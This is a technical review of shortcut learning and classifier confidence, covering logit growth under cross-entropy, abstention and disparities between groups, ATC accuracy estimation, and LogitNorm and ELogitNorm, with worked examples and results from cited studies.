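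On Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's gains are smaller than the variation between runs. They may also reflect tuning, because Vasudeva and colleagues used one published setting for SGD but tried several learning rates and weight decays for Adam. On the language tasks, they tried only one learning rate for SGD, which is an unusual choice for such models. Retraining the last layer showed that even SGD's networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles, although they hardly used it in their predictions.

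### Competition in the XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof shows how the linear shortcut in their XOR model gets ahead of the stable feature, which is whether two inputs have the same sign. Early on, both features grow exponentially at comparable rates, but the shortcut also gets a steady push that is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. At this stage, the stable feature is far behind but not yet suppressed.

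Once the shortcut dominates, majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples about −γ. The stable feature then grows at a rate at most proportional to exp(−γ), apart from small terms. The shortcut's growth also slows and would stop at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share. When λ is 5%, this limit is 2.94, the same as for the background-only Waterbirds model. The theorem assumes λ is small enough that training ends before the shortcut reaches this limit.

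For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed a simplified model with one neuron. After the shortcut has reached its limit, the stable feature grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

A smaller minority group delays the point at which the stable feature overtakes the shortcut, but doesn't prevent it permanently. If the stable feature's weight starts at 0.001, this takes about 27 units of time (learning rate times steps) when the minority fraction λ is 5%, 84 when it is 1% and 570 when it is 0.1%.

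This route to a shortcut depends on cross-entropy flattening as margins grow, but margin maximization isn't needed to explain why a deep network relies on a shortcut early in training. While the shortcut dominates, the network misclassifies nearly all minority examples, so its loss is far above the threshold below which Lyu and Li's theorem applies. The XOR network also sees new examples at every step, so it can't memorize any. A network trained on Waterbirds can memorize its minority examples, but a max-margin theorem could describe the rest of its training only after it has fitted them.

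## What growing logits do to confidence on minority-group errors

In the two-point example with the hidden bird, the max-margin weights (5/3, 2/3) give a new photograph that is both hard and in the minority group, (0.2, −1), a margin of −1/3. During training the weights grow roughly like log t times (5/3, 2/3), so the margin on this photograph is about −⅓ log t. The confidence in the wrong class is then

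1 / (1 + exp(−⅓ log t)) = 1 / (1 + t^(−1/3))

This is 0.965 when log t is 10 and 0.9987 when log t is 20. Training error is zero the whole time.

The formula ignores the bounded remainder ρ. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, starting from zero, the margins of the two training examples approach log t − 0.66 (hard majority) and log t − 0.25 (easy minority). The new photograph equals −2/3 times the first example plus 1/3 times the second, so its margin is the same combination of their margins, −⅓ log t + 0.36. Including the remainder lowers the two confidences slightly, to 0.951 and 0.998.

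| Time t | Confidence on the hard majority example | Margin on the new photograph | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −1.18 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | −2.71 | 0.94 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.99999998 | −5.78 | 0.997 |

The classifier labels the new photograph correctly until about t = 1. At first the shortcut values of the two training examples, 1 and −1, cancel in the gradient, and only the stable weight grows. The easy minority example soon has the larger margin, so its gradient fades first. The hard majority example then increases the shortcut weight, and the prediction on the new photograph becomes wrong. After that, the loss on this photograph rises by about a third for each unit of log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t.

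Once the direction has settled, the odds that the classifier gives its predicted class on any input grow like t to the power |m|, whether or not the prediction is right. Here m is the input's margin under (5/3, 2/3). The odds grow like t on the training examples, where m = 1, and like the cube root of t on the error, where |m| = 1/3.

### Overconfidence and ranking

Many systems abstain when confidence is low, for example by passing an input to a person if confidence is below 0.95. In the worked example, this rule catches the error until about t = 20,000 and misses it after that. But the model is still less confident in the error than in either training example, so a higher cutoff would catch it again.

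With two classes, confidence increases with the size of the logit gap, so multiplying every gap by the same s > 1 doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence. A rule that accepts the most confident 80% of predictions therefore accepts the same inputs before and after the scaling. This kind of growth alone can't change whether errors rank below correct answers.

Direction can. Suppose the shortcut is three times as strong in a new photograph, (0.2, −3). Its margin is 1/3 − 2 = −5/3, so the classifier is more confident in this error than in its correct answer on the hard majority example, whose margin is 1. No cutoff accepts the correct answer and rejects the error. Shrinking the logits would make both confidences more modest without changing their order. (During real training the direction keeps turning as the logits grow, so the ranking can change over time, but the turning causes the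 change.)

A correct majority photograph (0.6, 1) has a margin of 5/3, so its confidence equals that of the error at (0.2, −3). No score computed from the logit gap alone can separate the two, although their features differ. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) combine softmax confidence with a distance computed from the features. They take the part of each image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation and measure how far it is from training images of the predicted class. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. Some gains were small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same vision transformer. The version whose confidence ranked errors less well gained more. These tests did not use shortcut groups, so they don't show how well the method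 would find errors like the one at (0.2, −3).

### Several classes and rounding

With three or more classes, multiplying all the logits by the same factor can reorder confidences, because confidence depends on the gaps to all the other classes. Suppose the winning class's logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 10 on image A, and by 1.3 and 1.3 on image B. The network is more confident on A, with 0.73 against 0.65. If all the logits are multiplied by 5, it becomes more confident on B, with 0.997 against 0.993, because only the gap to the closest class matters at large scales. This growth improves the confidence ranking if A is the error and worsens it if B is.

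Rounding is the other exception, because all predictions beyond the 32-bit limit, a logit gap of about 16.6, tie at a confidence of exactly 1. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space and found that confidence had become a much worse guide to errors. They then measured how often rounding occurred in ordinary test sets, and how it affected the chance that a correct prediction outranks an error:

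| Network and test set | Rounded to 1 in 32-bit | Ranking, 16-bit | Ranking, 32-bit | Ranking, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 53% | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 47% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Convolutional network, SVHN | 17% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

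Rounding affects the transformers more because they are more accurate and more confident. On CIFAR-10, the transformer classified 98.8% of the images correctly, but rounding still hid much of the information about which ones it got wrong. This is easy to fix because the logits still contain the order. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax.

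Softmax collapse can begin abruptly as the weight norm increases. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) held the norm fixed during training and recorded how often the 32-bit softmax collapsed. The rate was zero at a norm of 62 and 31% at a norm of 68.

Ties can improve the ranking. In the worked example, the error at (0.2, −3) reaches the 32-bit limit when log t is about 11, and the hard majority example reaches it when log t is about 17. From then on the two tie, which is better than ranking the error higher.

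### When the labels are noisy

Growing logits can also make confidence unreliable without a shift in the data, if the labels are partly random. Wu and colleagues study this case for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. The label of an input x is +1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x·w*)), where w* is a fixed vector of true weights. They define the calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability for class +1 and the true probability.

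If the model has enough dimensions to fit the noisy training labels, its weights grow without limit. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new data then goes to infinity, and that the calibration error stays above a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

As with the background-only Waterbirds model, a larger scale makes the model more confident in its errors. For an input whose true probability of class +1 is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.50 at the correct logit gap of 1.39, 2.0 at a gap of 10 and 4.0 at a gap of 20. The predicted class is +1, the best choice, in all three cases. The theorem applies to every limiting direction that depends on the inputs, including that of w*, so even a classifier with the perfect direction would become badly calibrated from logit growth alone.

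Stopping early avoids this. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss has fallen to that of the true weights (or their most important components). The expected loss then approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows, and the calibration error goes to zero.

Fitting noisy labels also worsens the classifier's direction. For a class of problems in which only a few components of the input matter, Wu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the optimum by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the optimum. Rescaling the finished classifier can't make up the difference, because it doesn't change the direction.

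If the stable feature determines the label, the true probability is always 0 or 1, and near-certainty is correct wherever the prediction is correct. Wu and colleagues note that earlier analyses of such noiseless data imply no benefit from early stopping. With such data, overconfidence becomes a problem when the distribution shifts. Suppose a saturated classifier gets only photographs like (0.2, −1) wrong, and these make up one in 20,000 during training. Its average confidence of nearly 1 is then too high by only 0.005 percentage points. If such photographs make up a fifth of the inputs in use, the same classifier's average confidence is too high by 20 percentage points.

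An average can also hide the problem in a standard test. If the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had been nearly certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by less than three percentage points on average, but by 40 points in the worst group.

### Abstaining can widen the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether confidence picks out the right errors on five datasets with known shortcuts. They trained standard networks, let them abstain on the least confident inputs, and tracked accuracy on the remaining inputs for each group. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the networks abstained more. Accuracy in the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, often did not:

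| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Smallest group's share of training data | Worst-group accuracy with more abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 0.9% | falls |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 1.2% | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung, from chest X-rays | support device, such as a chest drain | 4.9% | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comment | mention of Christianity | 0.9% | mixed |
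| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 0.7% | rises slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the network was about an input in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group, but not equally. When the network abstained on half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. Errors in the worst group matter in the X-ray dataset because that group is usually the patients who have the fluid but no device. Doctors treat the fluid with chest drains, so these patients include those who haven't been diagnosed yet.

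Jones and colleagues explain these results by the distribution of margins within each group. Abstaining below a threshold τ removes every example whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Of the examples that remain, the ones to the right of τ are correct and the ones to the left of −τ are errors, so accuracy depends on the relative size of the two tails. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, the density at τ is exp(2μτ) times the density at −τ. This ratio rises with τ when μ is positive and falls when μ is negative. For two such groups, the accuracy on accepted inputs is:

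| Threshold τ | Group with mean margin 1 | Group with mean margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 40% |
| 1 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |

Jones and colleagues prove the general version for symmetric distributions that satisfy a mild condition on the shape of the left tail. Abstention always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below. This fits CelebA, where the worst group starts below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst groups start above 50% but their margins have a longer tail on the side of the errors, and accuracy first rises and then falls as the model abstains more.

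A second result concerns groups whose accuracy starts above 50%. Jones and colleagues compare the real classifier with a benchmark that accepts as many correct and incorrect predictions at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifier can do at least as well in the worst group at every threshold only if enough of that group's margins lie near zero, where the first abstentions occur. If the error rate is 40% in the worst group and 3% elsewhere, the density of margins near zero must be more than 13 times as high in the worst group as elsewhere. The standard networks fell well short of the benchmark because their worst groups contained too many confident errors.

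This explanation does not depend on logit growth. Multiplying all the margins and the threshold by ten leaves every number in the last table unchanged, and Jones and colleagues prove the same for any increasing transformation that treats positive and negative margins alike. The groups differ in where their margins lie relative to zero, which depends on the features the network uses.

Results from their remedy support the same conclusion. They trained networks with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which uses group labels to minimize the training loss of the worst group. The groups' margin distributions became much more alike, and abstention then generally raised accuracy in the worst group too. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because on CelebA and Waterbirds the group DRO networks also had a weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than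 the standard networks and a much lower learning rate.

Some confident errors are due to wrong labels. Even with group DRO, two MultiNLI groups lost accuracy at very high confidence thresholds. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 had the wrong label.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of abstaining classifiers into several parts, including ranking errors. It recommends reporting these parts separately for sensitive groups and checking confidence scores for spurious correlations.

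### Confidence during training

Jones and colleagues' margin distributions describe finished networks, so they can't show whether the networks grew more confident in their errors during training. Puli and colleagues tracked loss during training on their 300-dimensional linear task. Over the first 10,000 epochs, the minority group's training loss approached zero, while its test loss stayed above the majority group's. Growing confidence in wrong answers could explain the higher test loss, but so could a higher error rate, and the average loss doesn't separate the two.

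More recently, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* plotted a network's confidence at the end of training over a grid of new synthetic images, which was possible because the images depend on only two numbers. In a version of the dataset with one minority group, the network misclassified that whole group. Its confidence was lower for one of the majority groups near the boundary with another majority group, which the study attributes to the two groups' unequal sizes.

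*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identified Waterbirds training images whose predictions were easy to disturb after training, then retrained with more weight on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain. This suggests that a network's predictions on memorized exceptions are fragile, as one would expect if it recognizes them by incidental details. Fragile predictions can still be confident, however, and the result comes from a single run on one dataset.

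A direct test would be to track the same minority-group errors through training and record their confidence and their rank among all predictions. Scaling the logits should raise their confidence without changing their rank.

### Estimating accuracy after the shortcut changes

Confidence can still be informative after a shortcut has reversed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use it to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the error rate on labelled data from the original source. They then estimate the error rate on the new data as the share of its inputs below the same threshold.

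Garg and colleagues analyze ATC on one of the easy-to-learn tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues. After multiplication by the label, the stable feature is uniformly distributed between two positive values, and the shortcut is 1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. Only the share of minority examples changes between the source and the new data. Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough data, ATC correctly estimates accuracy on the new data for any linear classifier that puts positive weight on the stable feature, however much it relies on the shortcut.

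For example, with weights (5/3, 2/3) and a stable feature that ranges from 0.2 to 1, every majority example has a margin of at least 1 and is therefore classified correctly. A minority example is misclassified when its stable value is below 0.4, which is the case for a quarter of that group. If the threshold on margin size is 1/6, no majority examples fall below it. The minority examples below it have stable values between 0.3 and 0.5, and they also make up a quarter of the group. The share of examples below the threshold equals the error rate in each group, so it also equals the overall error rate for any mixture of the two.

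If the minority's share rises from 5% to 90%, the error rate rises from 1.25% to 22.5%, and ATC predicts this exactly. The more obvious estimate, one minus the average confidence, falls too low as the logits grow. It predicts an error rate of 9% when the weights are multiplied by 10, and only 5% when they are multiplied by 20. ATC is unaffected because its threshold grows with the logits.

But a correct total doesn't identify the individual errors. Only half of the minority examples below the threshold are wrong. The total is still correct because the correct examples below the threshold, with stable values from 0.4 to 0.5, are as numerous as the errors above it, with stable values from 0.2 to 0.3. A system that abstained below this threshold would still make half of its errors, including the most confident ones.

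Garg and colleagues also tested ATC on real data. On CivilComments, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, or 11.0 after temperature scaling. ATC's estimate was off by 7.1 points with or without temperature scaling, because scaling can't change the order of confidences in a two-class task. Across natural variants of the thousand-class ImageNet, the best version of ATC was off by 0.8 points, versus 6.0 for temperature-scaled average confidence. All the methods did much worse when the new images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from training. On one such benchmark, ATC was off by about 11 points.

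The guarantee depends on what else changes with the shortcut. Suppose the new photographs are also harder, with stable values only between 0.2 and 0.4. The model then misclassifies every minority example, but only half of them fall below the threshold. If minority examples make up 90% of the photographs, ATC predicts an error rate of 45% when the true rate is 90%. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures in general, because the same unlabelled inputs could have different labels, and therefore different error rates.

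## What logit normalization changes and what it leaves alone

The most direct way to stop logits from growing is to take their length out of the loss. Wei and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name logit normalization, or LogitNorm. During training, they divide the logit vector f by its own length ‖f‖ and by a fixed temperature τ, and then compute cross-entropy on the result:

loss = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_i exp(f_i / (τ‖f‖))]

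The normalized logits always have length 1/τ, so the network can lower this loss only by turning the logit vector.

### The gradient of the normalized loss

Write f̂ for the unit vector f/‖f‖, p for the probabilities computed from the normalized logits, and e_y for the vector with a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the normalized logits is p − e_y, as in ordinary training. A small change in f affects f̂ only through the part of the change that is perpendicular to f, so the derivative of f̂ is (I − f̂f̂ᵀ)/‖f‖. The matrix I − f̂f̂ᵀ removes whatever lies along f̂. The chain rule gives

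gradient = (1 / (τ‖f‖)) (I − f̂f̂ᵀ)(p − e_y)

This vector is orthogonal to the logits, so a longer logit vector never lowers the loss.

Doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit and leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged. The loss gradient with respect to these parameters is therefore orthogonal to the parameter vector, and gradient flow keeps that vector's norm constant. LogitNorm thus removes the cause of the growth that Soudry and colleagues measured in the last layer.

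Each finite step orthogonal to the weights lengthens them slightly, while weight decay shrinks them. Nothing else in the loss counteracts the shrinking, which probably explains why LogitNorm networks produce such short logit vectors. Wei and colleagues measured a mean length of 1.48 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 12.80 after ordinary training.

### Training confidence and reported confidence

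Training confidence can still become very high when the logit vector has a fixed length. For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues set τ to 0.04, which gives the normalized logits a length of 25. In a unit vector with k entries, one entry can exceed all the others by at most √(k/(k − 1)), or 1.054 for ten classes. The largest possible gap between normalized logits is therefore 26.4. At that gap, the nine wrong classes have a combined probability of about three in a hundred billion, well below the level at which 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidence to exactly 1.

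A larger τ limits confidence during training. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss can't fall below log(1 + (k − 1)exp(−2/τ)), which is 0.80 for ten classes and τ = 1. The actual minimum in that case is about 1.42, because their bound assumes a gap of 2 between logits, which a unit vector can't reach. Confidence in the right class therefore can't exceed about 24% during training. They warn that such a high lower bound makes optimization difficult, and they found that small values of τ worked better.

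At test time, confidence is computed from the raw logits, so it can differ widely from the training confidence, which uses normalized logits. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 1.3 and 0.7 for a training image. The raw gap is 0.6, which gives a test confidence of 0.65. The logit vector has length 1.48, and dividing the gap by this length and by τ = 0.04 gives a normalized gap of 10.2 and a training confidence of 0.99996.

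On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm made calibration much worse before temperature scaling but slightly better after it. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence. Wei and colleagues report an error of 66.95% for LogitNorm, compared with 3.20% for ordinary training. Since LogitNorm's accuracy was 94.7%, its average confidence must have been about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for the ordinary network.

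In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) also computed calibration error from the normalized logits used in the loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 4.1%, compared with 58.7% from the raw logits and 3.3% for an ordinary network. With the normalized logits, then, the LogitNorm network was no better calibrated than the ordinary one. Its reported confidence is low mostly because the factor 1/(τ‖f‖) is left out at test time.

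### Results on unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues designed LogitNorm for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing inputs that belong to none of the training classes. The usual measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD images accepted when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary test images. LogitNorm hardly changed classification accuracy, but it lowered the average FPR95 across six sets of OOD images from 49.5% to 15.7% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

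Shorter logits alone did not produce this improvement. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a penalty on logit length reduced the mean length to 1.90, but FPR95 rose to 57.6%. With the penalty, logits were almost as long on house numbers (1.74) as on CIFAR-10 images, whereas with LogitNorm they were only a third as long (0.49). The LogitNorm loss does not depend on logit length, so this difference is a side effect of training and is not guaranteed to appear for every kind of unfamiliar image.

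Later tests support this. Ding and colleagues separated OOD images that resemble the training classes ("near") from those that don't ("far"). They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing would give 50%. ELogitNorm is their modification of LogitNorm.

| Training data | OOD images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
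|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

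LogitNorm improved far detection in all four cases but made near detection worse in three. On the full ImageNet, near detection declined because AUROC fell from 72.1 to 67.5 on one of the two near sets, though it rose from 80.0 to 81.7 on the other.

Minority-group errors differ from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because they involve images from the training classes that the network misclassifies. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied how well confidence identifies a classifier's mistakes. Popular OOD methods often made confidence less useful for this, and on the CIFAR datasets an ordinary network's confidence identified mistakes better than that of a network trained with LogitNorm. They argue that these methods squeeze the confidences of familiar images into a narrower range to separate them from unfamiliar ones, so correct and incorrect predictions overlap more. Uniform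 squeezing would preserve the ranking, so the overlap must come from changes in what the network computes.

### Feature collapse and a different scaling factor

Ding and colleagues traced LogitNorm's weaknesses to the feature vector z, the input to the last layer. The logits are Wᵀz + b, where W holds the last layer's weights and b its biases. They found that LogitNorm concentrates the features in a few directions, with almost no variation in many of the others, which they call dimensional collapse. They also trained a network with only two features so they could plot them, and saw that the features of out-of-distribution (OOD) images lay close to the origin.

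In their networks the biases were small, so the length of the logits was roughly proportional to the length of z. Dividing by ‖f‖ is then roughly like dividing by the features' distance from the origin, and they argue that this encourages the features to collapse towards the origin. The gradient above doesn't support such a direct pull, because if the biases are negligible, the gradient with respect to z is also orthogonal to z. Weight decay is a more likely reason for short feature vectors.

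Their replacement, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from z to the decision boundaries around the predicted class c:

D(z) = average over i ≠ c of |(w_c − w_i)·z + b_c − b_i| / ‖w_c − w_i‖

Here w_i is the last layer's weight vector for class i. LogitNorm's approximate scaling factor, ‖z‖, is zero at a single point, while D(z) is zero wherever all the boundaries of the predicted class meet. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, that is a 503-dimensional space. Ding and colleagues report that the features vary in more directions with D(z). After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.11%, about the same as cross-entropy's 95.10% and higher than LogitNorm's 94.83%.

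ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune, but the scale of the last layer's weights plays that role. Doubling all the last layer's weights and biases leaves D(z) unchanged and doubles the logits, so the scaled logits also double and the loss on a correctly classified example falls. Training can no longer lower the loss just by lengthening the features, but it can again do so by scaling up the last layer. On separable data, only weight decay or the end of training limits that layer's growth.

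### Margins in the majority and minority groups

None of these experiments tests whether normalization makes a network rely less on a shortcut, but the following derivation from the loss gives some indication.

LogitNorm normalizes each example separately. A majority image with a raw margin of 5 and a minority image with a raw margin of 0.5 have the same loss if their logit vectors point in the same direction, so LogitNorm does not penalize unequal raw margins. By contrast, Puli and colleagues propose countering shortcuts with losses that push every example towards the same raw margin.

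This is clearest in two-class tasks such as Waterbirds and CelebA. If the two logits are m and −m, the logit vector has length √2|m|, so dividing by it leaves only the sign of m. With τ = 0.04, the loss is essentially zero for any correct prediction and 35.4 for any wrong one. The gradient is zero in both cases, so training can't widen a correct margin or fix an error.

In the two-point example with the hidden bird, suppose a single output, with weight a on the stable feature and weight b on the shortcut, determines the two opposite logits. Every classifier with a positive a and a ratio b/a between −0.2 and 1 labels both training examples correctly and has exactly the same LogitNorm loss. Only ratios below 0.2 also classify the new photograph (0.2, −1) correctly. Ordinary cross-entropy leads to a ratio of 0.4, which misclassifies it. Under LogitNorm, the gradient is zero throughout the range,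 so weights that start there don't change.

Real two-class networks usually have two separate outputs, which need not be opposite. Let g be the logit of the right class minus that of the wrong one, and s the average of the two. The gap between the normalized logits is then

(√2/τ) × g / √(g² + 4s²)

and the length of the gradient is 2|s|(1 − p_y) / (τ‖f‖²), where p_y is the normalized probability of the right class. Training can now proceed, either by widening g or by shrinking s. As s approaches zero, the gradient vanishes and the logits become opposite, with no particular size.

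Three consequences follow for shortcuts:

- If all gaps are close to zero at the start and s is the same for every image, every example has equal influence. For a linear output, the first step then has the same direction as with cross-entropy, so the shortcut gains just as much weight relative to the stable feature.
- With τ = 0.04, a fitted majority example soon stops contributing. At logits of 1.3 and 0.7, the factor 1 − p_y is already about 0.00004. Large majority margins can therefore hold back the stable feature just as they do under cross-entropy, even though the raw logits stay small.
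- Once the logits are opposite, confidence depends on ‖f‖ alone, which is the one quantity the loss does not train. Any ranking of errors by confidence then rests on a side effect.

LogitNorm removes one reason for relying on the shortcut, the tendency of cross-entropy to move the weights towards the max-margin direction, although weight decay can bring back a preference for short weight vectors. But the normalized loss does not favour the stable feature, so what the network learns early in training matters more.

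*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) raises a related objection for ambiguous images. It argues that even with logit length fixed, the direction of the logits can still cause overconfidence, because training turns every image's logits towards its label. Its example is a figure with a human body and a horse's head, labelled "horse", which a network classifies with 95% confidence. The proposed method gives each training image its own logit length, based on how closely its features resemble those of images the network has recently classified correctly. Training can then fit unusual images without turning their logits as far. If waterbirds on land count as unusual, this could backfire by reducing the pressure to fit the images that contradict the background shortcut.

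### Tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

Networks trained on Waterbirds often predict a bird class for a background with no bird in it. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) introduced a test for this using empty landscapes, which should get low confidence. A network trained with a strong correlation classified 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. At the usual threshold, five detection scores accepted 58% to 77% of the empty scenes as in-distribution, compared with 1% to 48% of OOD images without the shortcut.

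Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, ran this test on networks trained with LogitNorm. The CelebA version uses gray hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, and the OOD images show bald men. Regmi set τ to 1, which worked best on these datasets and limits training confidence to 80% for two classes. The results below use softmax confidence for the standard networks:

| Training data | OOD images | FPR95, standard | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, standard | AUROC, LogitNorm |
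|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | backgrounds without birds | 60.4 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| Waterbirds | ordinary OOD images | 50.9 | 57.2 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | bald men | 56.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| Aircraft models | models left out of training | 63.8 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Car models | models left out of training | 58.2 | 62.5 | 87.1 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary OOD images | 29.9 | 14.0 | 91.1 | 96.5 |

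LogitNorm halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but did not help on either shortcut dataset. The FPR95 of 100% on CelebA means that no threshold could accept 95% of the ordinary faces without also accepting every bald man, which can happen if many images tie at a low confidence. That figure exaggerates the decline, since AUROC on CelebA fell by less than a point, within the variation between runs. The three-point drop in AUROC on empty Waterbirds backgrounds is clearer evidence of a decline.

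These results fit the derivation, since both shortcut tasks have two classes. But they don't show that the shortcut is the cause. LogitNorm also did worse on ordinary OOD images for Waterbirds, and on aircraft and cars, where nobody had planted a shortcut.

The test also doesn't measure errors on minority groups, since an empty lake has no correct label, while a landbird over water does. No published experiment appears to report LogitNorm's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA or colored digits, or its confidence in its errors there, so whether it reduces reliance on a shortcut is still an open question.

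### Rescaling a finished network

Temperature scaling and other methods applied after training can't change the features. On Waterbirds, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gave a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the full picture. The logits for the two parts added up to approximately the logits for the whole. Suppose the bird contributes +2 to the logit gap in favour of the right class and the background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.73. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 turns the contributions into +0.5 and −0.75. Confidence falls to 0.56, but the background still outweighs the bird by the same ratio.

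The held-out data used to choose the temperature usually contain the same correlation as the training set, so the model can remain overconfident on images where the correlation fails. For the background-only Waterbirds model with a logit gap of 10, the best temperature is 3.4 when the correlation in the held-out images is 95%. This lowers the model's confidence to 95%, which matches its average accuracy on those images. But it is also 95% confident on the minority images, all of which it gets wrong. On the balanced test set, its confidence is still 95%, while its accuracy is 50%.

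Regmi found that temperature scaling had almost no effect on the spurious tests, as expected, because it can't reorder two-class predictions. FPR95 went from 60.41% to 60.37% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 55.5% on CelebA, and these small changes presumably come from rounding.

Dividing each image's logits by their own length after training is more flexible, because the divisor varies between images. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the mean logit, then divide by the p-norm, (Σ|f_i|^p)^(1/p), and use the largest resulting value as the confidence score. They choose p on held-out data, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough for ImageNet. Ordinary length is the p-norm with p = 2, but values around 5 or 6 worked much better on average.

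Logit normalization was tested on 84 already trained ImageNet classifiers. Each was scored on how well its confidence ranked errors below correct answers, with 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The worst network's score improved from 0.44 to 0.17. The method noticeably helped 58 of the 84 networks. For the others, softmax confidence was already as good as any alternative tested. After tuning, differences between networks in selective performance depended almost entirely on their accuracy.

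Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that improved most with normalization tended to be underconfident, with too much probability spread over unlikely classes. A large p in the norm reduces the influence of those classes. These results contradicted their expectation that normalization would work by correcting overconfidence.

The gains persisted under some changes in the data, including corruptions such as noise and blur, though these don't reverse a shortcut. On moderately corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. Rejecting the lowest-scoring predictions could restore 80.8% accuracy on the remaining images, which made up 52.3% of the total with softmax confidence and 58.6% with the normalized score.

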